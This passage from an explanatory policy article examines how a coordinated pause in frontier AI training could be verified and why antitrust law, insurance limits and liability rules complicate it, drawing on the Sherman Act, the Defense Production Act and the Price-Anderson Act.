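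The cheapest halts are also the hardest to verify. An inspector could read a data centre's electricity meter to confirm that it was idle, but the meter would not show whether busy chips were serving customers or training a model. Pretraining leaves some traces because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly, whereas chips serving customers can work in small, separate groups. Limiting the connections between those groups would make a large pretraining run much slower. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model spends most of the time producing answers, as it does for customers.

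Embedded evaluators could inspect records of what the chips were doing, which may be enough to verify an agreement between American companies. But China and the US would each be unlikely to accept the word of the other's evaluators. Fist and colleagues therefore want the government to speed up work on verification technology for agreements between parties that don't trust each other.

American competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between rivals to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Developers that agreed with one another to stop training could face prosecution, and customers could sue them for three times the customers' losses.

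Developers can legally jointly ask Congress for a slowdown, and each may stop on its own. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular agreement, although its answer would not prevent customers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it gives companies that join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust claims. A law ordering every developer to slow down would be simpler, since the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves.

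### Who pays for a catastrophe?

Liability could also lead a developer to stop, if it expected to pay for the harm it caused. Insurers would normally help by charging riskier companies more, but they may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, a risk that Nolan found in Anthropic's prospectus.

Losses are hard to insure when they are large, and also when many can happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model and one flaw can cause all the losses at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in 100. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second case.

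The US faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance, now about $500 million per site, and to share the cost of a larger accident through a pool of roughly $16 billion. In return, it caps their liability. A similar pool for AI developers would cover serious accidents, but a cap would weaken their reason to be careful.

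Amodei opposes any weakening of liability. He thinks developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. He also thinks liability is not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees because "the incentives do not line up".

Suppose a two-month halt would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. The halt is then worth $5 billion to the world. Shareholders in a developer worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that amount, so the halt is worth at most $750 million to them. Even if the developer kept using its chips and the halt cost only $1.55 billion, the threat of being sued would not be enough to make the developer stop.
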